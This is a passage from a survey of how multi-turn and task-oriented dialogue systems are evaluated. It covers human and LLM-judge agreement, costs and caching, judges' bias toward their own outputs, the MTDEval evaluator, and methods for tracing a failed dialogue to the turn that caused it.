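Comparing whole dialogues can still be difficult for outside readers. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system they thought the user would find more satisfying, or "about the same". They gave the same answer 47% of the time, and kappa was only 0.19. When the researchers left out ties, agreement rose to 65% and kappa to 0.30. The readers had to judge tone, clarity and how well the system suited the user's way of communicating, and to ignore task completion, on which they would probably have agreed more often.

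## How reliable are LLM judges at each level, and what do they cost?

An automatic score can be almost useless for judging a single conversation and still rank systems well. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, found this by testing 23 automatic metrics, before LLM judges became common. The table shows the Pearson correlation of five metrics with human ratings on DSTC9, which contains 2,200 conversations between people and open-domain chatbots.

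| Metric | Across single dialogues | Across system averages |
|---|---|---|
| FlowScore | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| PredictiveEngage | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| DynaEval | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| USR | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| GRADE | −0.08 | −0.67 |

Averaging cancels random errors. Suppose that differences between systems account for a share $\rho$ of the variation in both the metric and the human ratings, that the two agree perfectly on those differences, and that everything else is unrelated noise. With $n$ dialogues per system, the correlation between the averages is

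$$r_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, the correlation is 0.10 for single dialogues, 0.53 for averages of ten and 0.96 for averages of 200. DSTC9 probably has about 200 dialogues for each of 11 systems. (The paper gives 20 systems for DSTC9 and 11 for another dataset, but its significance marks fit only if the two numbers are swapped.)

Averaging can't remove an error that recurs in every dialogue with the same system. GRADE had a slight tendency to score worse dialogues higher, and averaging its scores by system turned this into a strong tendency to score worse systems higher.

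LLM judges are also more reliable when their ratings are averaged across dialogues. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a judge's coherence ratings agreed only moderately with people's on single dialogues, with a weighted kappa of 0.51. But when people rated two systems significantly differently, the judge ranked them in the same order 84% of the time. That figure excludes pairs that people did not rate significantly differently, which are the pairs where a developer would most want help.

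### Judges' accuracy on replies and on dialogues

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 30 models as judges on six datasets of single replies and six of whole dialogues. Five of the six dialogue datasets had no human ratings for the qualities in the study, so it used ratings from GPT-4 instead. Only the comparisons with human ratings are a fair test, and the next table gives their average Pearson correlations.

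| Judge | Single replies | Whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

All three judges did better on dialogues than on replies, but this may be due to differences in the human ratings. The dialogue figures come only from FED, where human raters agreed well with each other, while the reply figures include ConTurE's much noisier ratings.

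The same study planted faults in replies and dialogues, and counted a fault as detected if the judge's score fell by more than a set margin. ChatGPT detected the fault in 73% of dialogues where a message had been swapped for an unrelated one, but in only 7.5% of dialogues where a speaker contradicted themselves and 10% of single replies that contradicted the conversation. Averaged over all the planted faults, PaLM 2 detected 40% in replies and 35% in dialogues, while ChatGPT detected 22% in each. A judge's scores can evidently correlate well with human ratings overall even if the judge misses most faults of a particular kind.

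These models are now old. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three recent low-priced judges on samples of FED's replies and dialogues. The table shows how often each judge's grade matched the human average. The last row compares each human rater with the average of the others.

| Judge | Single replies (%) | Whole dialogues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.7 | 46.7 |
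| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.6 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.5 | 46.9 |
| One human rater | 63.8 | 64.9 |

Here the judges did worse on dialogues, both in absolute terms and relative to people. But on weighted kappa, which is more lenient towards near misses, the judges averaged 0.39 on replies and 0.35 on dialogues, against 0.36 and 0.29 for a human rater, so their lead over the human was larger on dialogues. (These averages include a fourth judge, a cheap classifier.) The judges tended to grade more harshly than people, which probably reduced their exact matches but left many of their grades only one step away. Because the measures disagree and the dialogue sample is small, neither level has a clear advantage.

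An LLM judge's agreement with people may depend more on how narrow the question is than on the level. In ToolTurns, the judge's kappa with people was 0.68 on whether the agent had fulfilled a request and 0.53 on the five aspects of dialogue quality. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue systems, gave its judges a written checklist for each response, and the best reached 0.87. These results come from different data, but they are consistent with the human results for ABC-Eval, where annotators agreed more on narrow yes/no labels than on general ratings.

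With a good rubric, LLM judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, even on whole conversations. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) had 12 people rate 37 conversations on four qualities. GPT-5's average kappa with these raters was 0.68, compared with 0.65 between two raters. The method also labels faults turn by turn, but the study did not check those labels against human ones. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 matched the majority of five experts on 89% of its verdicts about spoken conversations, while the experts agreed with each other 77% to 88% of the time. A majority vote is easier to match than one expert because it cancels individual slips, so the higher figure doesn't make the model better than an expert.

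Results for small open models are much worse. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict students' ratings of their own conversations with six chatbots, using only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The organisers' baseline, a simple prompt for Llama 3 8B, beat both teams with an average rank correlation of 0.17 over ten qualities. That average ignores minus signs, and it falls to 0.12 when they are included. The correlation for overall quality was higher, at 0.38.

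The competition also gave entrants only 185 dialogues for development, and *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) reports that many of them lacked scores for some qualities. More worryingly, every automatic method favoured Mistral's chatbot, which the students ranked significantly lower, and more dialogues would not correct this shared preference.

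### What a deployed judge missed

Agreement statistics don't show how many real faults a judge finds. *Catching One in Five* measured this for the food-ordering agent mentioned earlier, which serves customers of a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. A program generated test conversations with five to nine user messages each, covering 34 kinds of scenario, such as large orders and cancellations.

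An LLM judge gave each conversation a pass or fail for brand voice, personalisation and understanding the user's intent, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed overall. An analyst read every message and tool call to establish the real faults, and counted a problem as a pattern only if it recurred. In the largest batch, a second reviewer tried to refute each of the 147 suspected problems, and 85 survived.

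| Batch | Found by people | Caught automatically | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 recurring patterns | 2 (22%) | 6% to 55% |
| Second (100 conversations) | 23 defects | 0 (0%) | 0% to 14% |

The paper attributes both results to the gate, but this is hard to reconcile with the numbering of the conversations. The first batch seems to be part of the second, in which the gate failed nothing, so the two catches probably came from the judge's scores, which the system logged separately.

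People also miss faults. When two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The judge's true recall may therefore be even lower.

The missed faults were mostly those that require comparing turns. The ratings in the last column are the researchers' own estimates, not measured rates.

| Fault | Evidence needed | How often caught |
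|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | One reply | Sometimes |
| Reply in the wrong language | One reply | Sometimes |
| Wrong price or total | One reply and the cart | Seldom |
| Item in the cart that nobody ordered | Several turns | Seldom |
| Order placed without clear confirmation, or confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very seldom |
| "Confirm my order" applied to the wrong offer | Most of the conversation | Almost never |

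In one scenario, a customer asks for the total on a flat white, then how much caffeine it has, then whether it is stronger than a latte, and finally tells the agent to confirm the order. The final message refers to an offer from three turns earlier. The agent's last reply can look fine even if the agent has lost track of that offer or changed its price.

Zhang and colleagues give three causes for the low recall:

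1. The judge scores the final reply of a turn, so it can't detect a fault that lies in the difference between two turns.
2. The rubric has no category for many faults. Half of the 30 patterns that people confirmed concerned the state of the order, safeguards, recovery or safety, none of which the judge could score.
3. The gate ignores the judge's scores. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, doesn't respond or breaks a fixed rule.

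Reading the whole transcript would address only the first cause, and the judge would still need the contents of the cart at each turn. The full transcript would not add a category to the rubric or connect the scores to the gate.

The judge may already have had the transcript. The paper describes it as scoring the transcript, and it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, mostly about the cart or the confirmation step. A judge that saw only single replies could hardly have written so many. None of these notes caused a failure at the gate, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rubric and the gate explain most of the misses. But they did not check how many of the notes were correct, so letting the notes fail a conversation at the gate might also block many good conversations.

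### Correcting the defect rate for missed cases

If a judge's error rates are known, a standard formula can correct the defect rate it reports. Let $\pi$ be the true share of defective conversations, $s_e$ the share of defective ones that the judge flags (its sensitivity), and $s_p$ the share of good ones that it passes (its specificity). The share it flags is then $p = s_e\pi + (1-s_p)(1-\pi)$. Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

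$$\hat\pi = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

Suppose a judge flags 10% of conversations and catches 20% of the defective ones. If it never flags a good conversation, the true defect rate is $0.10/0.20 = 50\%$. If it wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, the estimate falls to 33%. If it wrongly flags 10% of them, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone would explain every flag.

The correction is useless for the ordering agent's second batch. People had found 23 defects, but the gate flagged nothing, so $p$ is 0 and the estimate can't rise above 0. Zhang and colleagues also warn that they never measured specificity and that they measured sensitivity for recurring patterns, whereas the formula needs it for single conversations or turns. To use the correction, a developer needs people to label a random sample that includes conversations the judge passed.

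### Do judges favour their own models?

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models play a doctor in 200 simulated consultations and then judge the results. Two came from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and a ninth model played every patient. Each consultation had eight messages, four from each side. Every judge ranked the eight models' consultations for a scenario separately after two, four, six and eight messages, without knowing which model had produced each one.

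A judge might rank its own consultation first because it really is the best, so the study measured bias by comparing the rank a judge gave its own consultation with the average rank from the other seven judges. If a judge ranks its own consultation second and the others rank it 3.5 on average, the bias is +1.5 places.

| Messages visible | Average bias, in places | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
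| 4 | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| 6 | +0.62 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| 8 | +0.61 | 0.53 to 0.69 |

The bias did not clearly depend on conversation length ($p = 0.17$), though individual judges varied. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias grew from 0.77 places at two messages to 1.20 at eight, while the smaller Qwen model's shrank from 0.32 to 0.11. Every judgement covered the conversation so far, so the study doesn't show whether rating replies one at a time would reduce the bias.

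On 620 single medical questions, the average bias was larger, at 1.22 places. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it slightly, so hiding the names does little to prevent it. Judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this figure includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't separate preference for the family from preference for the judge's own answers.

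All of these comparisons are with other LLM judges. Physicians had not finished their review, so nobody yet knows which judges' rankings are closer to expert opinion. Another problem is that doubling a text's length improved its rank by 1.3 places for single answers and 1.7 to 3.0 places for consultations.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn dialogue, found no such favouritism. Its three judges gave models from their own family an extra 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Perhaps item-by-item decisions depend less on a judge's taste than a ranking does. But Ansari and colleagues found almost the same bias with and without a rubric, so a rubric alone evidently doesn't remove it. TD-EVAL's checks, with three judges and three agents, were too small to settle the question.

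Using judges from several companies should reduce the effect of each one's bias toward its own outputs, but it will not cancel errors they share. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the judges agreed with each other more than with people on both FED samples, and the median of several judges' scores never clearly beat the best single judge.

### How many tokens each level needs

People remember what they have just read, but an LLM judge usually has to process the whole history again for every turn it scores. Suppose a dialogue has $T$ turns of $L$ tokens each, counting the user's message and the reply. Reading it once takes $LT$ tokens. Scoring each turn with the conversation before it takes

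$$L(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{LT(T+1)}{2}$$

which is $(T+1)/2$ times as much. A method with a separate prompt for each of three criteria, like TD-EVAL's turn-level step, triples the second figure. The table assumes 300 tokens per turn and leaves out the instructions and the judge's output.

| Turns | Whole dialogue, once | Each turn with its history | Each turn, three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
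| 5 | 1,500 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 16,500 | 49,500 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 63,000 | 189,000 |
| 40 | 12,000 | 246,000 | 738,000 |

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a 20-turn dialogue would cost an LLM judge 0.6 cents to process once and 19 cents to score turn by turn on three criteria. In a study by Finch and colleagues, human annotation cost about 94 cents per dialogue for dialogue-level ratings and $6.65 for turn-level ratings. The LLM judge is far cheaper at both levels, but turn-level scoring costs it about 30 times as much as a single pass, while turn-level ratings cost about seven times as much as dialogue-level ratings for human annotators.

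An evaluator can use fewer tokens by showing the judge only recent turns. Showing at most five turns cuts the 63,000 tokens to 27,000, but the judge would then miss faults like the lost coffee order if the offer came before those turns.

A judge can also give turn-level detail while reading the dialogue once, as with CoReflect's notes on each reply. The judge in RankJudge names the worst round along with the better dialogue. This adds some output, which usually costs more per token than input, but the judge doesn't have to read the dialogue again. The drawback is that the judge assesses the early turns with hindsight, since it has already read the later ones.

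### Caching

Caching changes these sums a great deal. Many providers charge less for text at the start of a prompt if they have recently processed exactly the same text. When a judge scores turn 12, it has already processed turns 1 to 11. If reused tokens cost a fraction $c$ of the normal price, the cost of scoring every turn, in full-price tokens, is

$$LT + c\,\frac{LT(T-1)}{2}$$

For 20 turns, this is $6{,}000 + 57{,}000c$. At a tenth of the normal price ($c = 0.1$), the total is 11,700, so scoring every turn costs about twice as much as one reading instead of ten times as much. At half price ($c = 0.5$), the total is 34,500.

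The order of the prompt matters, because caching works only up to the first difference. If each of three criteria comes before the conversation, the judge builds three separate caches and the total is 35,100. If the conversation comes first, the second and third criteria can reuse all of it, and the total falls to 24,300. (These figures ignore any fee for storing the text, and assume that the requests arrive before the cache expires.)

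The cost of an LLM judge depends on more than input tokens. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent each criterion separately instead of the whole rubric at once, they made about five times as many requests but paid only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Their judges also wrote out reasoning, which is billed as output, so the repeated input was probably only part of the expense. The roughly 5,000 separate verdicts cost between $2 and $20, depending on the judge.

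### Comparing many systems

The cost of pairwise comparison grows as quickly for LLM judges as for human raters. $N$ systems form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and the judge has to read two dialogues for each comparison. The table gives the judge's input, without caching, for ten systems with 100 dialogues each and 20 turns per dialogue.

| Method | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|
| Rate each dialogue once | 6 |
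| Compare every system with one fixed rival | 10.8 |
| Compare every pair of systems | 54 |
| Score every turn with its history | 63 |
| Compare every pair, in both orders | 108 |

Evaluators often run each pairwise comparison in both orders because judges can favour whichever dialogue comes first. Comparing all pairs in just one order takes $N-1$ times as many tokens as rating each dialogue once, while scoring every turn takes $(T+1)/2$ times as many. With 20-turn dialogues, one-order comparison takes more tokens than turn-level scoring once there are 12 systems. Adding an eleventh system would take 12 million tokens if it is compared with the other ten, but only 0.6 million if each of its dialogues is rated once.

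### MTDEval: one evaluator trained on five judges

Asking several LLM judges about every dialogue multiplies the cost again. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) collect the judges' preferences once and train a small model, MTDEval, to reproduce them. Five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, compared about 11,000 pairs of dialogues, choosing A, B or "fair" overall and on each of ten qualities.

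MTDEval converts a dialogue into a list of numbers with an 8-billion-parameter language model, and a small network turns those numbers into a quality score $f$. Only the small network learns during training. The probability that dialogue B is really better than A is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(B) - f(A)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty in each dialogue's quality.

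Training also estimates how reliable each judge is. For judge $j$, $\alpha_j$ is the probability of choosing B when B is better, and $\beta_j$ is the probability of choosing A when A is better. With $v_j = 1$ for a vote for B and 0 for a vote for A, the probability of the votes on one pair is

$$p\prod_j \alpha_j^{v_j}(1-\alpha_j)^{1-v_j} + (1-p)\prod_j \beta_j^{1-v_j}(1-\beta_j)^{v_j}$$

Training looks for the scores and reliabilities that make all the recorded votes most likely. It ignores "fair" votes and needs no human labels.

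Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy can overrule a majority. Suppose a judge who is right 90% of the time prefers B, two who are right 60% of the time prefer A, and $p$ starts at one half. The probability of these votes is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$ if B is better and $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$ if A is better, so the probability that B is better is $0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036)$, or 80%.

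The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If all five favor long answers, their agreement will look like reliability, and MTDEval will learn the same bias. Rao and Callison-Burch found shared errors in newer judges, which suggests that this is a real risk.

The table compares MTDEval with the best of four large models on human preferences, leaving out ties.

| Test set | MTDEval (%) | Best large model (%) |
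|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| Daily-MTD (everyday conversations) | 81.9 | 80.7 |
| xDial-IEval (empathetic chatbots) | 86.1 | 90.1 |

MTDEval is weaker at rating single dialogues on MT-Bench, where its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.55, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. Enlarging the panel of judges may add little, since removing DeepSeek-R1, the most reliable judge, lowered the pairwise results by at most 1.6 points.

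MTDEval takes 0.10 seconds per dialogue, compared with 0.23 to 2.32 seconds for nine other open models on the same hardware, because it calculates a score directly instead of generating text. It also scores each dialogue once and compares dialogues by subtracting their scores, which avoids the faster growth of pairwise comparison as systems are added. Ten systems with 100 dialogues each need 1,000 scores rather than 4,500 comparisons.

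Building MTDEval took about 55,000 judgements by large models. A developer who instead put every comparison to all five judges would use that many in about 11,000 comparisons, so MTDEval saves judgements only beyond that point, leaving aside the cost of training. Tang and colleagues trained it mainly on everyday conversations, so a bank or an airline would have to check it on its own dialogues first. Because MTDEval scores only whole dialogues, a developer who gets a low score still has to find the turn that caused it.

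## Can a poor dialogue score be traced to the turns that caused it?

"The turn at fault" in a poor dialogue can mean the turn with the lowest score, the first turn with a mistake, or the turn whose correction would have saved the dialogue, and these can be three different turns.

### One failed booking, three turns to blame

In this made-up dialogue, a user wants a hotel room from 12 June for at most €150 a night. The rater reads the messages but can't see what the agent enters in the booking form.

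| Turn | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks which part of town the user prefers | 5 |
| 2 | Suggests two hotels, one of which costs €170 | 3 |
| 3 | Accepts the user's choice of the cheaper hotel, but enters 12 July in the form | 5 |
| 4 | Answers a question about parking by praising the hotel's restaurant | 1 |
| 5 | Books the room and confirms, without repeating the date | 5 |

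The user arrives on 12 June and has no room. The booking failed because of turn 3, which the rater gave a 5. Turn 4 has the lowest score, but a proper answer about parking would not have changed the booking. The first mistake, at turn 2, did no harm because the user chose the cheaper hotel. Fault labels like those in ABC-Eval would record the visible mistakes but not which one caused the failure.

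In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake like the one at turn 3 a decisive error because correcting it turns failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.

A developer could look for the decisive error by replaying the dialogue. They would restore the conversation and the booking system to their state just before a suspect reply, replace that reply with a correct one, and let the same agent continue with a simulated user. They would then check whether the booking succeeds.

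One replay is not enough, because the agent may not repeat its later mistakes. Suppose the agent enters the wrong month only 30% of the time. If the developer corrects turn 2 and runs the rest again, the booking will probably succeed, even though the correction made no difference. The developer has to replay the dialogue many times with the original reply and many times with the corrected one, then compare the success rates. The rates below are invented too.

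| Turn | Success with the original reply | Success with a corrected reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 10% | 95% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% |

Turn 3 is the earliest turn where the correction makes a difference. Correcting turn 5 also helps, because the user could have objected if the agent had read the date back. But testing four turns with 20 runs of each version takes up to 160 continuations, and the difference between two success rates would still have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

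The formal definition from Zhang and colleagues differs from this procedure by assuming that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make turn 2 decisive, because a dialogue with no mistakes from turn 2 onwards would succeed. The first wrong turn would then nearly always be the decisive one. The two remain distinct only if the agent itself continues the dialogue after the correction, with its usual chance of making mistakes.

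### Finding a single planted flaw

*RankJudge*, published in May 2026, tests LLM judges on conversations where the answer is known in advance. GPT-5.5 writes two conversations about the same document, which may be a machine learning paper, a biomedical study or a company's annual report. In one of them, it plants a flaw in a single reply. There are seven types of flaw:

- contradicting an earlier reply
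- evading the question
- burying the answer in a disorganised reply
- inventing an answer
- forgetting an earlier instruction
- failing to ask for a needed clarification
- refusing unnecessarily

Both conversations include a situation where the flaw could occur. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user in each conversation asks something the document can't answer, and the assistant in the better one admits that it doesn't know. Judges therefore can't find the worse conversation just by looking for a trick question.

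The judge names the better conversation, the round with the flaw, and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right. The final benchmark has 652 of the 1,200 conversation pairs that GPT-5.5 generated. It excludes pairs that failed automatic checks, pairs on which every judge got the same result, and the hardest 5%, which were the most likely to have wrong labels.

The 21 judges have Elo ratings. Each pair of conversations counts as an opponent, and a judge wins by getting all three answers right. Ratings range from 762 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The pairs also have ratings, so the Elo formula can estimate a judge's chance of getting all three answers right. The next table shows these estimates for pairs of median difficulty.

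| Judge | Elo | Invented answer or unnecessary refusal (849) | Missing clarification (1525) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 99.8% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 98% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38% | 1% |

A judge can easily check invented answers and refusals against the document, but a missing clarification is much harder to spot because the reply looks like a good answer. The judge has to realise that the question could have meant something else.

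*RankJudge* does not report how often judges choose the right conversation but blame the wrong round. It gives a full breakdown for only one pair, in which the flaw was an evasive second reply about a company's business risks. Of the 21 judges, 17 chose the right conversation, but 4 of those blamed the wrong round. One pair can't establish a general rate, and the judges' results on this pair barely matched their overall ability. GPT-5.5, ranked second overall, chose the wrong conversation, while gpt-oss-20b got all three answers right.

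Weak judges seem to have more trouble naming the flaw. In another published example, gpt-oss-20b found the right conversation and round but called an unnecessary refusal an evasion. The weakest judges overused "evasion" by up to 42 percentage points. However, leaving the type of flaw out of the scoring hardly changed the judges' ranking (rank correlation 0.97), so judges that name flaws well also tend to locate them well.

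Better instructions may not help much. None of four new prompts raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt. One of the four made Opus compare several possible types of flaw before choosing.

The judges also scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10 on a sample of 100 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the flawed conversations more than 4 points lower on average, but the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges. A developer using one of those judges might not notice that a dialogue needed investigating.

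The task is easier than tracing a fault in a real conversation because the prompt specifies that the worse conversation has exactly one bad reply, whereas a real one may have several or none. With a single flaw, the lowest-scoring turn, the first wrong turn and the decisive turn should be the same, so the benchmark can't show whether judges confuse them. Some of the ratings also depend on which model wrote the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead of GPT-5.5, Opus rose from 11th place to 3rd and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th, while the order of the other judges stayed almost the same.

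### Failures with several mistakes

Zhang and colleagues tested judges on logs in which several steps may be wrong. The logs record 184 failures by 127 teams of AI agents, rather than conversations with users. The agents in each team work together on a question, such as one that requires browsing several websites. Software assembled most of the teams for particular questions, and their logs have at most ten steps. The exception is Magentic-One, which was built by hand and has logs of up to 130 steps.

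Three experts read the logs and marked the decisive error and the agent responsible. Their labels are informed opinions about what would have happened, because they did not replay the logs to establish the errors. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

GPT-4o then searched for the same errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first step it labeled a mistake, and repeatedly picking which half of the log contained the error. The table shows its accuracy in percent, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question.

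| Method | Assembled teams: right agent | Right step | Magentic-One: right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 52.7 | 13.0 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 37.1 | 20.3 | 44.0 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log was clearly the best way to find the responsible agent, but on the shorter logs it found the responsible step less often than guessing would. Judging step by step was better at finding the step, though only slightly better than chance on those logs. On Magentic-One, its lead over reading the whole log was only 3.5 points, or about two logs, since the percentages imply there were fewer than 60.

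The step-by-step method stops at the first apparent mistake, so it looks for the first wrong step rather than the decisive one, and a single false alarm ends the search. On the assembled teams, it found the right step 25.5% of the time when given the correct answer and 15.3% of the time without it.

An approximate location is easier to find than the exact step. On Magentic-One, reading the whole log came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, compared with 34% for judging step by step. This could save a lot of reading in a 100-step log, but "within five turns" covers most of a ten-turn dialogue. Accuracy on the exact step also fell close to zero for all three methods on the longest logs.

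Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the methods. GPT-4o first read the whole log to name the agent at fault, then judged only that agent's steps one at a time. The combination found the right step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One logs but used about 149,000 tokens per log, compared with 88,000 for judging every step and 17,000 for reading the log once.

Pooling the results worked better than relying on any single result. All three methods attributed the most failures to Magentic-One's web-browsing agent, as did the experts. The developer of a booking agent could similarly count how often a judge attributes a failure to the step where the agent enters dates. The count might reveal a weak point even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

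These figures date from 2025, and newer models may well do better. Stronger reasoning alone did not reliably improve results at the time, as DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4o on three of four measures. Faulty turns may also be easier to find in dialogues with users, because a user who complains or repeats a question gives the judge a clue that most agent logs lack.

### Splitting one rating among the turns

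Often the only evidence is a user's rating of the whole conversation. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, train a model to divide such a rating among the turns. The model reads a reply and the conversation before it and gives the reply a score $r_t$. Training minimises the squared difference between the overall rating $R$ and the sum of the scores:

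$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \Bigl(R - \sum_{t} r_t\Bigr)^2$$

averaged over many conversations. The model needs no turn ratings, and once trained, it can score the replies in a new conversation.

Tracing a poor dialogue score to particular turns is difficult because many different sets of turn scores have the same sum. Suppose the turn scores in a five-turn dialogue must add up to its rating of 10. Scores of 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 fit, and so do 3, 3, 3, −2, 3. No turn is at fault in the first set, but turn 4 is in the second.

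More dialogues rule out some ways of splitting a rating among turns, because the model has to score similar replies similarly across dialogues. If dialogues with a false promise get lower ratings than otherwise similar ones, the model can learn to give false promises low scores. But some splits still fit equally well. If every dialogue has one greeting and one goodbye, adding 2 points to every greeting and taking 2 from every goodbye leaves all the totals unchanged. In general, if the scores $r_t$ fit, so do $r_t + d_t$ for any adjustments $d_t$ that add up to zero in every training dialogue.

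The data in this study made the problem harder. It came from 1,656 video conversations between strangers, which lasted 31 minutes on average. One participant's rating of how positive they felt had to cover about 159 turns (here, each speaker's contribution counts as a turn). Lee and colleagues therefore added a second source of evidence, the listener's face. Software labelled each facial reaction as positive ($f_t = 1$) or not ($f_t = 0$), and the full objective is

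$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{face}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{face}}$ is the average of $(f_t - r_t)^2$ and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The model sees facial reactions only during training, so it can later score text alone.

A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), uses a language model, o3-mini, to split the overall rating into turn scores. o3-mini receives the transcript, the rating and an instruction that the scores must add up to it. In one version, it also receives descriptions of the listener's face, gaze and voice. A smaller model then learns to predict the turn scores from the text.

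The table compares the methods on two tests. The first measures the root-mean-square error when turn scores are summed to estimate the overall rating. The second measures how much higher the scores are for turns that received a positive facial reaction than for other turns.

| Source of the turn scores | Typical error in the total | Difference for positive reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for every conversation | 15.7 | 0 |
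| Overall ratings only | 13.1 | 0.007 |
| Facial reactions only | 39.3 | 0.256 |
| Overall ratings and facial reactions | 13.3 | 0.063 |
| o3-mini, text only | 5.0 | −0.001 |
| o3-mini, text and behaviour | 4.9 | 0.012 |

The text-only version of o3-mini's method fits the totals far better than the model trained on ratings and faces, yet its scores are unrelated to the listeners' reactions. A good fit to the total is therefore poor evidence that the split across turns is right. Lee and colleagues found that, with overall ratings alone, the turn scores varied little and often drifted towards the average, much like the split of 2, 2, 2, 2, 2.

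Facial reactions are an imperfect test, since people also smile out of politeness and the methods that learned from faces have an advantage on it. When people instead read the text and judged whether an utterance would make the listener feel good, the difference was only 0.087.

Another way to test the turn scores is to train a chatbot on them. In the first study, people judged that 44% of replies met the criterion for positivity after training on ratings and faces, compared with 27% for the original chatbot. Training on ratings alone lowered the figure to 16%, so an uninformative split can evidently do harm. In the follow-up's separate comparison, the text-only scores from o3-mini did about as well (25%) as the scores from ratings and faces (26%), against 22% for the original chatbot, so the text-only scores must contain something useful that facial reactions don't capture.

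Even an accurate model of this kind would not necessarily identify the turn that caused a low score. It learns which replies tend to occur in conversations with low ratings. An apology often follows a mistake, so the model could learn to give apologies low scores even though they help. The attention weights in Bodigutla and colleagues' joint model have the same limitation. Replaying the dialogue without the apology would avoid this error, because the dialogue would not improve.

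### Whether a judge's reasons match the user's

Once developers have found a poor turn, they need to know what was wrong with it. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* provides unusually direct evidence because the users explained their own ratings. 115 people planned meals, gifts, trips or courses of study with an AI assistant in Chinese, and rated 8,060 replies from 1 to 5. Whenever they gave a 3 or less, they also chose the main reason: too little detail, too little variety, an unmet requirement, advice they could not use, or something else.

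The LLM judge described earlier, which receives a memory of each user's past ratings, has to give a score and then a reason from the same list. Its scores agreed only modestly with the users' own, with a rank correlation of 0.37 on 6,474 replies. Its F1 for finding replies that the user rated 3 or less was 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the best judge without a memory. About 16% of the rated replies were that poor, so flagging every reply would give an F1 of about 0.27. These results come from Qwen3-8B, a small model, but using GPT-5.4-mini instead raised the F1 only from 0.41 to 0.42 on a subset of 20 users.

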